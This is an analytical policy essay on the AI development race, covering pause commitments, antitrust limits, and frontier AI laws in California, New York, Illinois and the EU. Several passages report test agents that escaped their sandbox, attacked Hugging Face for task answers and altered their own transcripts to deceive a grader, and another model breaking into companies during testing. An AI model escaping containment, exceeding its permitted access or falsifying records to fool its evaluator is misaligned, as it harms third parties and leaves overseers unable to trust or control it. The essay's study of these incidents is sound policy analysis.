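Suppose developers A and B each choose between slowing down and racing. The numbers show how good each outcome is for each developer, with A's score first. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing, whatever the other does.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by racing whatever B does, getting 4 instead of 3 if B slows and 1 instead of 0 if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 each they would get if both slowed.

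Now suppose winning the race alone is worth only 2, because the winner might lose control of the AI it built. This turns the game into a stag hunt, named after hunters who can each catch a hare alone but must work together to catch a stag.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now prefers to slow down if B does, and to race if B races. If q is the probability that B slows down, A's expected payoff is 3q from slowing down and 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q from racing, so A should slow down if q is at least 1/2.

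A conditional commitment ("we will slow down if you do") can solve the stag hunt as long as each side can check what the other is doing. Neither side wants to cheat, so checking only has to reassure each that it won't be slowing down alone.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side still gains by cheating after the other has slowed, so a check helps only if a penalty follows. Suppose the scores are monthly, the deal is to last ten months, and A goes back to racing as soon as it catches B cheating. B gains 1 a month until A finds out and loses 2 a month afterwards. If A finds out after one month, B ends up 17 worse off (1 − 9 × 2). If A takes seven months, B gains 7 and loses 6, so it ends up 1 better off. When the final date is known, either side can always gain by cheating in the last month because the other has no time left to respond, so the deal needs a penalty from outside or an end date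 that nobody knows in advance.

Outsiders can't tell from a developer's statements whether it thinks it would gain more by slowing down with its rivals or by racing ahead while they slow down. A company that intends to cheat also wants its rivals to slow down, so it has good reason to sound cooperative.

### What the research on races adds

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that competition could lead companies to invest less in safety than they would all like. In such a situation, each company "believes it is in their interest to defect rather than cooperate", in words quoted by Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

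They identify five conditions that make cooperation more likely, and each corresponds to a number in the examples above:

- more trust that the others will cooperate (a higher q)
- a larger benefit when everyone cooperates (the 3)
- a smaller loss for a company that cooperates alone (the 0)
- a smaller gain for a company that exploits the others (the 4, or the 2)
- a worse result when nobody cooperates (the 1)

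This makes the problem look less hopeless than a fixed prisoner's dilemma, because companies and governments can change the conditions for cooperation. For example, joint safety research raises the shared benefit, and openness to inspection raises trust.

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, simulated a race to test whether voluntary promises would help. Two developers need about 100 steps to reach a prize of 10,000. At each step, a developer either takes safety precautions at a cost of 1, or skips them and moves 1.5 times as fast. The two also share an income of 4 per step in proportion to their speed. A developer that skips precautions risks a disaster that wipes out its gains.

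With these values, the race can be a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, depending on the risk of disaster. Two careful developers get about 51 each per step. If the risk is 50%, a careless developer facing a careful one can expect about 76, which makes the race a prisoner's dilemma. If the risk is 70%, the careless developer can expect only about 46, and the race is a stag hunt.

The two companies together do better with precautions once the risk exceeds about 33%. But developers in the simulation tend to copy whatever has worked best for others, and mostly stay careless until the risk reaches about 78%. Punishing every careless developer can narrow this gap, but it also discourages the risk-taking below 33% that Han and colleagues regard as useful innovation.

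They therefore let developers choose whether to sign a safety promise. The promise binds only if both sign, and only a developer that signs and then breaks it can be slowed down as punishment. When the danger was between 33% and 78%, this usually led to less carelessness than punishment without a choice, and below 33% it left developers free to take risks. In the lower part of the danger range, the most successful strategy was a conditional commitment: sign, take precautions if the other developer signs too, race if it refuses, and punish it if it cheats. When punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers signed and then cheated.

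The result supports promises with penalties, but the simulation leaves out the main reason for worrying about AI, which is harm to the public. In a disaster, the careless developer loses its winnings and nobody else is harmed, which is why a 30% risk can count as acceptable. If the public's losses were included, precautions would be worthwhile at a much lower risk, and leaving developers free to refuse the promise would look far less attractive. The simulation also assumes that signatories can easily discover any breach.

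### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI promised in its 2018 Charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The company would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

A promise like this could prevent the most dangerous part of a race, when two companies are close to the goal and each is tempted to skip the last tests. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a competitor is close enough and careful enough, and a company that has spent billions trying to win will rarely conclude that a rival meets both conditions.

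There is no public record of OpenAI applying the clause to anyone. Anthropic is an obvious candidate because its founders came from OpenAI and it made a declaration about research automation in November, but OpenAI has continued to compete with it for customers, staff and chips.

### From a conditional offer to a public appeal

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called on all developers to pause training their most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no company paused. According to Felstead, this was because none could be confident the others would follow.

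Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system develops its own successor without human help. The company had not reached that point, but its engineers were already shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Anthropic said it expected to "slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It envisioned several well-funded developers in several countries stopping under the same conditions, with each able to check that the others had stopped.

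This is a loosely worded conditional commitment. "We expect that we would" is weaker than "we will". Anthropic also did not say what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide, although it acknowledged that a credible pause needs all of these. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* dismissed the offer as a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would never stop.

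In the July petition, more than 1,300 employees, drawn from every American frontier developer, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it from their official accounts. The companies risked little by doing so, because the petition asked only to prepare the option to slow down, which commits nobody to using it.

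### The Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's pauses

The danger became more concrete when OpenAI lost control of its test agents. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well AI can exploit software flaws. About 1,200 of them escaped their isolated environment and exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. Some attacked Hugging Face in search of answers to the tasks. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* adds that they altered the transcripts of their own activity to deceive the program that graded them.

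Amodei wrote that other developers should each act as if the attack had happened to them, and several had reason to. In September, after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test in May (KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*). An accident at one company can bring regulation or public anger on all of them, which makes racing less attractive and moves the situation towards a stag hunt. But Google took four months to disclose the break-ins, which shows why rivals could not rely on each other's reports.

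OpenAI paused some of its work without waiting for its competitors. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, August). Holland & Knight reports that OpenAI also slowed other development and paused work on its next Astra model. A second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered the training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains that a research model had gained limited access to the internet. Frontier training has since resumed without a live internet connection.

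No earlier promise required OpenAI to make either pause. The pauses show that a developer will stop for its own reasons when it has just lost control of a model and expects the fix to take only days or weeks. They are much weaker evidence that it would stop for a year because an agreement required it, while its own systems seemed to be working.

### Amodei's two essays

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for AI's abilities to improve more slowly. He was worried about AI's growing role in its own development and about the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk if they were spent on alignment research.

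Amodei proposed three steps. Each developer would admit outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. *Шефът на "Антропик": Развитието на най-мощните модели с изкуствен интелект*, a Bulgarian account in 24 часа, lists four possible levels of international agreement: a ban on clearly dangerous uses, joint tests before release, a speed limit on AI self-improvement, and a general slowdown or pause. Amodei considered a general slowdown or pause unlikely in the near future.

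Anthropic committed itself only to admitting evaluators. Altman replied the same day that he agreed about the pace and that OpenAI would admit evaluators too ("we will do the same", quoted by Reece (2026), in *Pacing the frontier*). Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expressed support. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not, arguing that developers already have a strong incentive to correct their models because nobody will buy a dangerous product, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. His argument works for harm that customers notice and suffer themselves, but not for harm to non-customers, such as Hugging Face in OpenAI's test.

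In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) moved the emphasis from agreements to legislation. He called for laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, limit self-improvement, and let regulators halt models whose safeguards did not match their abilities. He rejected a full halt to AI development as neither feasible nor desirable. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he set no test for when it would reach that conclusion.

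He also announced several measures that Anthropic was taking alone. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) give the details. The table lists these measures beside the steps that need other parties.

| Measure | Who must act | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators with employee-like access | Each developer | Anthropic and OpenAI have admitted some |
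| Delay of at least six weeks in early training of the next model | Anthropic | Under way; smaller research projects continue |
| Technical staff moved to safety and security | Anthropic | Dozens moved, more than 100 moving |
| 14-day wait before a new frontier model helps to improve its successors | Anthropic | On trial |
| Wait of about 60–90 days for the same purpose | All frontier developers, by law | Proposed |
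| Common limits on the pace of development | Developers in democratic countries, with government help | Companies have held safety talks but announced no limit |
| Limits shared with China | Governments | The White House has taken steps towards a hotline for reporting incidents |

Every measure now under way is therefore one that a company can take or abandon on its own. The 14-day wait exempts safety and security research, and Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work. The wait is also much shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to require.

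OpenAI leaders Altman and Brockman responded to the second essay within hours. They proposed flexible limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). These limits would affect a later stage of development than a delay in the next training run would.

### What evaluators inside a company can check

A joint slowdown requires somebody who can tell each developer what the others are doing. An evaluator working on site, with a staff login and access to training records, could confirm that a large training run had not begun, see whether a new model was helping to build its successor during the 14-day wait, and read internal incident reports. An outsider cannot do this. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside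 as one answering questions about recipes.

If the same evaluators worked at several companies, they could confirm that each had slowed down and still keep its methods for building models secret from its rivals. This would greatly raise p, the chance that somebody detects a breach.

Even evaluators working inside a company would find some things hard to check. They can count the chips used in a training run, but a developer could make faster progress with the same chips by finding better methods. They can confirm that a company has run its safety tests, but if the science of testing is immature, a model may pass and still be dangerous. Evaluators also depend on the company to show them everything relevant. Mowshowitz writes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access it promised, because both want to protect their intellectual property.

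Amodei wanted evaluators to publish their main findings without editorial control by the company. But a company can still withhold the evidence behind those findings, as Anthropic did with much of METR's October study. A rival deciding whether to slow down would then have to trust METR's judgment without being able to check the reasoning.

It is also difficult to keep evaluators independent of the developers they inspect. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that supervisors work inside banks because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. An AI developer that invites evaluators in can later revoke their access. Karpf also expects badly paid evaluators to apply for jobs at the company they inspect, and well-paid ones to depend on its money. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act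 as an evaluator. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, though the magazine points to a funder co-founded by Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president.

Evaluators' ties to developers don't make their findings false. METR, for example, told the public that Anthropic might already have crossed its research threshold, days before the company said it had. But evaluators can only report a breach. A joint slowdown would also need someone with the power to act on the report, and no developer has given an outside evaluator the right to stop its training.

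### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts assess most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing benefits for competition against harms. They condemn a few kinds, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, without hearing any justification.

A joint slowdown looks a lot like an agreement to restrict competition, because competitors would be agreeing when to develop and sell their products. Good intentions may not protect them. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding on the ground that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court rejected that defence because antitrust law is based on the assumption that competition leads to better results. Felstead thinks judges might be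 more lenient about catastrophic risks to people who are not party to any transaction, but a company's lawyers may still fear years of litigation and damages of three times the actual loss.

Four consumers who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September 2026. They claim that an agreement to slow improvement gives subscribers less for their money, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They want to represent all paying subscribers nationwide, receive triple damages and get an order to stop the conduct.

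The plaintiffs' evidence consists of public statements. They allege that the companies' leaders "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" an illegal agreement (quoted in Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Amodei had written that the government would need to grant "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The plaintiffs treat this as proof that he knew the plan was legally risky, and they treat Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver as proof of intent.

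The plaintiffs still have to prove that there was an agreement. Praising a rival's essay is different from accepting a limit, and Altman's most specific promise was to admit evaluators, which doesn't reduce output. New products also kept coming out, including three Claude models that, according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic released between the first essay and the second. Even so, the suit could discourage executives from discussing a slowdown in public, and the public would then know less about their plans.

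The suit is also an example of interdependence working against caution. Customers who want better products can sue over a slowdown, but people whom a reckless release might harm have no similar claim until the harm occurs.

### Designs that might be lawful

The legal risk depends on how much the companies promise one another. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous abilities, and the others pause work on similar models when they are notified. Everyone resumes once they have dealt with the danger.

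Companies that each decide for themselves whether to pause take little legal risk, but they have little assurance that the others will join in. A formal agreement with penalties would provide that assurance, but a court might condemn it outright. A middle option is for each company to sign a separate contract with a common auditor, which would run the tests and trigger the pauses. This would be easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back another's products. Commitment, notification, verification and penalties make a pause effective, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

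Companies can share information about dangers more freely than they can agree to slow down. In 2014, American competition authorities stated that exchanging technical data about cyberattacks was unlikely to break the law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* proposes this statement as a model for sharing safety findings, but notes that the statement does not settle whether companies may coordinate release dates or the pace of development. Developers can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance.

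Officials have shown little interest in an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption together (The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any developer with a concrete concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, argued that legitimate safety collaboration needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it, according to Mondaq.

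The simplest solution is a law that requires every frontier developer to stop at the same threshold. Companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear. The government could also punish a developer that continued past the threshold, which would lower the gain from cheating and help solve the prisoner's dilemma.

### Self-interest, smaller rivals and China

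Many critics doubt Amodei's motives. He published the first essay while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and, in Karpf's view, winning the race. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but notes that he was "not worried enough to delay going public". David Sacks called the request for an exemption a pretext for building a cartel. A leading company may well favor a rule that preserves the current ranking.

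However, some of Amodei's proposals would be odd choices for a company seeking protection. He wants developers to stay liable for harm from carelessness even if they have followed every regulation, and he wants states to be free to pass stricter laws than Congress. The 60–90-day wait would apply to models that greatly advance the frontier, so it would bind the leaders most and give others time to catch up. His motives also matter less for a law than for a voluntary promise, because Anthropic could not drop a law when it became inconvenient.

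Smaller companies have a stronger complaint about the cost of compliance. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". A permanent team of evaluators would be a minor expense for Anthropic but a serious one for a company with a hundredth of its revenue. Amodei's principles apply only to developers at or near the frontier, which would spare most small companies for now. But a company trying to reach the frontier would face these costs before it had the revenue to cover them. Lawmakers would therefore need to set the threshold carefully, and perhaps pay for some of the inspections.

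The hardest objection to answer is that if Chinese developers kept racing, an American slowdown might only change who reached the most dangerous systems first. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", while the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development.

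How much this matters depends on how long the slowdown lasts. Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months. A six-week delay would use up at most about a quarter of that gap, while one or two years could use up all of it. Chinese progress might also slow if it depends partly on copying American models. Amodei wants stricter controls on chip exports to preserve the lead.

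Those controls could make an agreement with China harder to reach. The New Indian Express describes a model of a two-country race, by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the leader may pause while the laggard speeds up to overtake it. In the model, the laggard stops doing this if it comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, but having fewer chips does not stop it. This favours sharing evidence of accidents with Beijing, which Amodei's first essay mentions in one sentence.

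Verification would be harder than in earlier arms agreements. The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them. Satellites could count the missiles that later treaties limited, but they cannot measure how quickly an AI system is improving its successor. The two governments could more easily start with measures that both can observe, such as joint tests of models before release. A speed limit on self-improvement would require each to admit inspectors to its data centres.

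## Laws that turn a developer's promises into duties

A joint slowdown needs somebody who can punish a company that cheats. Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union give public officials a similar power, although it doesn't cover the pace of development. Each large developer writes its own safety policy, called a safety framework, and the laws require it to publish the framework, follow it and report serious incidents. When Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late under its first scaling policy, it noted the lapse in a log. Under these laws, an attorney general could sue over a similar lapse.

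*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explains why legislators chose to let companies pick their own precautions, while making them disclose the evidence for those precautions and letting officials check. Developers have most of the technical knowledge, and AI changes so fast that a detailed rule may soon be useless. But waiting for better evidence could leave the public exposed.

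### Four laws

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A large developer's framework must address ten topics, including dangerous capabilities, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the risks of models used only inside the company. With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and report any "critical safety incident" within 15 days.

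The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies much of this word for word but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write further rules and is funded by the large developers.

Illinois adopted SB 315 in July 2026. The law requires large developers to hire an independent auditor, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits are annual, and Latham & Watkins notes that neither California nor New York requires anything similar.

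The EU's AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. Stricter duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice, published in July 2025, turns these duties into specific steps, such as writing a safety framework and giving it to the European Commission's AI Office. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that declines must show another way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

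| Law | Who has the fullest duties | Who enforces it | Maximum fine | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers above $500 million in revenue | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |
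| EU AI Act | Developers of models with systemic risk | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |

### A policy its author can rewrite

SB 53 punishes a large developer that fails to follow its own framework, but it lets the developer change the framework. The developer has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification, so it could weaken the framework up to a month before explaining why. No official has to approve the change, and the law sets no minimum level of safety. New York's rule is the same.

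The law can therefore make a company describe its policy truthfully without ensuring that the policy is good. For example, the framework must describe how the company "approaches" outside assessment, so a company that seldom uses outside assessors could comply by saying so.

In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document that could go further than the law. Two months later, it removed the promise to pause from the voluntary policy. SB 53 requires Anthropic to follow its compliance framework, but the promise was not in that framework, so the law did not protect the promise.

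Putting the promise there would have made little difference. Anthropic published version 3.0 together with its reasons for the change, so it would have met the 30-day rule immediately. The law would have helped only if Anthropic had left the promise in writing and secretly broken it.

SB 53 also covers the voluntary policy to some extent, because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. But it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, and that exemption would probably protect a company that meant to keep a promise and later changed its mind.

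The duty to comply also gives lawyers a reason to keep frameworks vague. A company that promises 40 hours of testing by outside experts can be fined for stopping at 30, but it is much harder to prove that a company broke a promise of "appropriate" testing. A developer can instead keep two documents, one ambitious and one cautious. That may be better than having only a cautious one, but the full legal duty applies only to the cautious document.

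European law is stronger on this point because it requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risk regardless of their own frameworks. A developer could therefore follow a weak framework fully and still break the law. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. New York nearly adopted a substantive rule too. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped that ban.

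### What the fines are worth

The American fines can do little by themselves to meet the hostage condition, pH ≥ G. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day, so the company takes in the maximum Californian fine in about eight minutes.

Suppose a new model would raise revenue by 10%, or $18.5 million a day, and the company can release it a week early by skipping tests that its framework requires. The gain, G, is about $130 million. With a fine of $1 million, p would have to be 130 to deter the company, so the fine would fail even if the company were certain to be caught.

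SB 53 has no rule for counting violations, so the attorney general might find many in a single episode. The EU's fine depends on the developer's revenue in the preceding year. If Anthropic's fourth quarter matches its third, its 2026 revenue will be about $50 billion, and the maximum fine in 2027 will be about $1.5 billion. The table shows what each law would need in order to cancel the gain.

| | Release one week early (G ≈ $130 million) | Release six weeks early (G ≈ $780 million) |
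|---|---|---|
| California | 130 violations, all proved | 780 violations, all proved |
| New York or Illinois | 44 violations, all proved | About 260 violations, all proved |
| EU | 9% chance of the maximum fine | 52% chance of the maximum fine |

These figures treat all the extra revenue as profit. If half of it went on costs, every requirement would fall by about half, but the American fines would still be far too small. The EU figures are too optimistic because the Commission must keep its fines proportionate and may impose much less than the maximum.

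The American maximum penalties used to be higher. Amendments cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York cut its maximums from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Even at California's original maximum, it would have taken 13 proven violations to cancel the gain from one week.

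A court judgment that carries only a small fine can still damage a company's reputation, because it leaves little doubt about who broke which promise. A listed company found to have misled the public about safety might also be sued by its shareholders, in which case the lawsuits and the reputational damage would each do it more harm than the fine.

### Who would notice

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident so narrowly that some alarming events may not count. Losing control of a model is reportable only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" is also reportable, but the term covers only risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Assembly's analysis shows that legislators had narrowed some categories to incidents that cause harm.

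The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody. But the agents altered records of their own activity, so OpenAI might still have had to report it under another category, which covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring. That category applies only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. A company's lawyers could dispute both conditions until the 15 days allowed for reporting had passed.

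Employees may be a better source. SB 53 protects safety staff who tell the attorney general that a developer has broken the law, including by failing to follow its published framework. An employee who suffers retaliation needs to show only that the report probably contributed to it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. The law does not cover reports to private evaluators such as METR, and legislators removed its protections for contractors.

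Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but must keep the full text for five years. An investigator with a subpoena could still find what they redacted.

Illinois's audits should raise p further starting in 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes them as part of a shift from disclosure to independent verification. But a compliance audit checks whether a developer meets its duties, so it cannot make up for a framework that requires too little. The developer also chooses and hires the auditor, as it does under the White House accord.

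### Enforcement so far

SB 53 made OpenAI's safety promises enforceable, but the company could still dispute what it had promised. The first accusation under the law came within six weeks of it taking effect. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The group said OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk but had not applied safeguards its framework required. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, and argued that the framework's wording was ambiguous and did not require those safeguards in this case.

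There is no public record of a fine under SB 53, or of an EU fine on a frontier developer under the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission has been able to impose such fines only since August, and serious investigations usually take longer than four months. The New York and Illinois laws do not yet apply.

California has used older laws instead. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes it as part of a broader inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents. In November he sued under the unfair competition and public nuisance laws, seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Each defendant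 would owe about $200,000 if a court counted the 80 or so occasions on which OpenAI allegedly lost control of its agents, and at least $42.5 million if it counted all of the more than 17,000 actions in the Hugging Face attack.

The other remedies could cost OpenAI more. Bonta wants a judge to order changes in how the company works and make it give up profits from the conduct, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The lawsuit could also produce a fuller account of what happened, because OpenAI would have to hand over evidence before a trial, according to the Stanford law professor Daniel Ho, interviewed in Myrow's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (2026). A settlement might prevent that.

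CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major developer has found. Other developers have had break-ins too, but a state with limited staff can't pursue them all at once, and suing the company with the most serious known incident gives the others a reason to check their own test environments.

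Myrow also reports that 15 other states have told OpenAI to preserve its records of the attack. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has an industry-wide inquiry that was disclosed in September 2026. Such inquiries can take years, so a frontier model may be obsolete before this one ends.

### Attempts to override the states

The federal government has tried to weaken state AI laws without passing a federal AI law. On 11 December 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission had already asked whether state AI laws might unlawfully obstruct telecommunications. California Attorney General Bonta and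 23 other attorneys general replied in a letter that the commission had no authority over AI, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the order's effect depends on Congress and the courts. The threat may still discourage enforcement, because an attorney general who brings the first case under SB 53 risks a ruling against the whole law. Using older laws, as Bonta did, avoids some of that risk.

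State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called it "absurd" for the federal government to do nothing about AI and tell the states to do nothing either, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). The three existing laws conflict little, partly because New York rewrote its law to match California's, though the administration's concern about 50 conflicting sets of rules is fair.

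SB 53 excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. It would therefore have been little help in a dispute like Anthropic's with the Defense Department, in which the federal government pressed the company to remove a safeguard.

### Damages and insurance

Civil liability is another kind of hostage, because a developer whose model harms people may have to compensate them. Unlike a fixed fine, compensation grows with the harm. Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI over ChatGPT, filed in June 2026, includes claims for negligence and for strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness. PPC Land (2026) reports that the suit also names Sam Altman personally. Personal liability could deter an executive even when the company could easily pay.

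Since January 2026, California has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). Victims must still prove that the company is responsible, which may be difficult. Hugging Face could trace its attackers to OpenAI, but people poisoned by a weapon might never learn which model helped someone make it.

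A company's liability is also limited to what it owns, just as its shareholders can lose only what they invested. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. For example, a developer worth $1.3 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value in late November, might consider spending $2 billion on a precaution that lowers the chance of a $5 trillion disaster by one in a thousand. The precaution would prevent $5 billion in expected harm, more than its price. But the developer can lose at most $1.3 trillion, so the precaution would reduce its own expected loss by only $1.3 billion, and it would do better to skip it.

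Insurance can help with smaller accidents. An insurer that might have to pay will want to inspect the developer's precautions and can charge a careless company more. But if the insurer cannot tell careful developers from careless ones, insurance encourages carelessness, because the developer has passed the loss to the insurer and gains nothing from extra care.

Insurance also cannot make up for the developer's limited wealth when a disaster is large enough. Every policy has a limit, and the insurer has no financial reason to care about damage above it. Anthropic warned investors in its share-sale filing of catastrophic incidents that it could not insure against. In nuclear power, for example, American law makes reactor operators jointly cover about $16 billion of damage from an accident and caps their liability there, leaving victims or taxpayers to bear the rest.

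To prevent such losses, a law must therefore punish or stop dangerous conduct before it hurts anyone. SB 53 punishes developers that ignore their frameworks, but its fines are very small. The Commission can stop dangerous conduct by restricting or withdrawing a model.

### Objections, and who lobbied for what

The three states let companies write their own frameworks, which mostly avoids the rigidity that critics often object to in AI laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Hyperdimensional's *Turning a Blind Eye*, which is scathing about several other Californian AI laws, describes SB 53 as largely harmless and in many ways good. But the flexibility that appeals to these critics also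 lets a company weaken its promises.

The cost to small firms is a weaker objection to the American laws. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue has to provide only a basic report on each model and reports of critical incidents, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act sets a fine for failing to provide them. This may be too lenient, because a well-funded laboratory that trained an extremely capable model but sold nothing would escape nearly all of the duties. According to SB 53, smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The EU sets no minimum revenue for its duties, so the objection about cost to small firms is stronger there.

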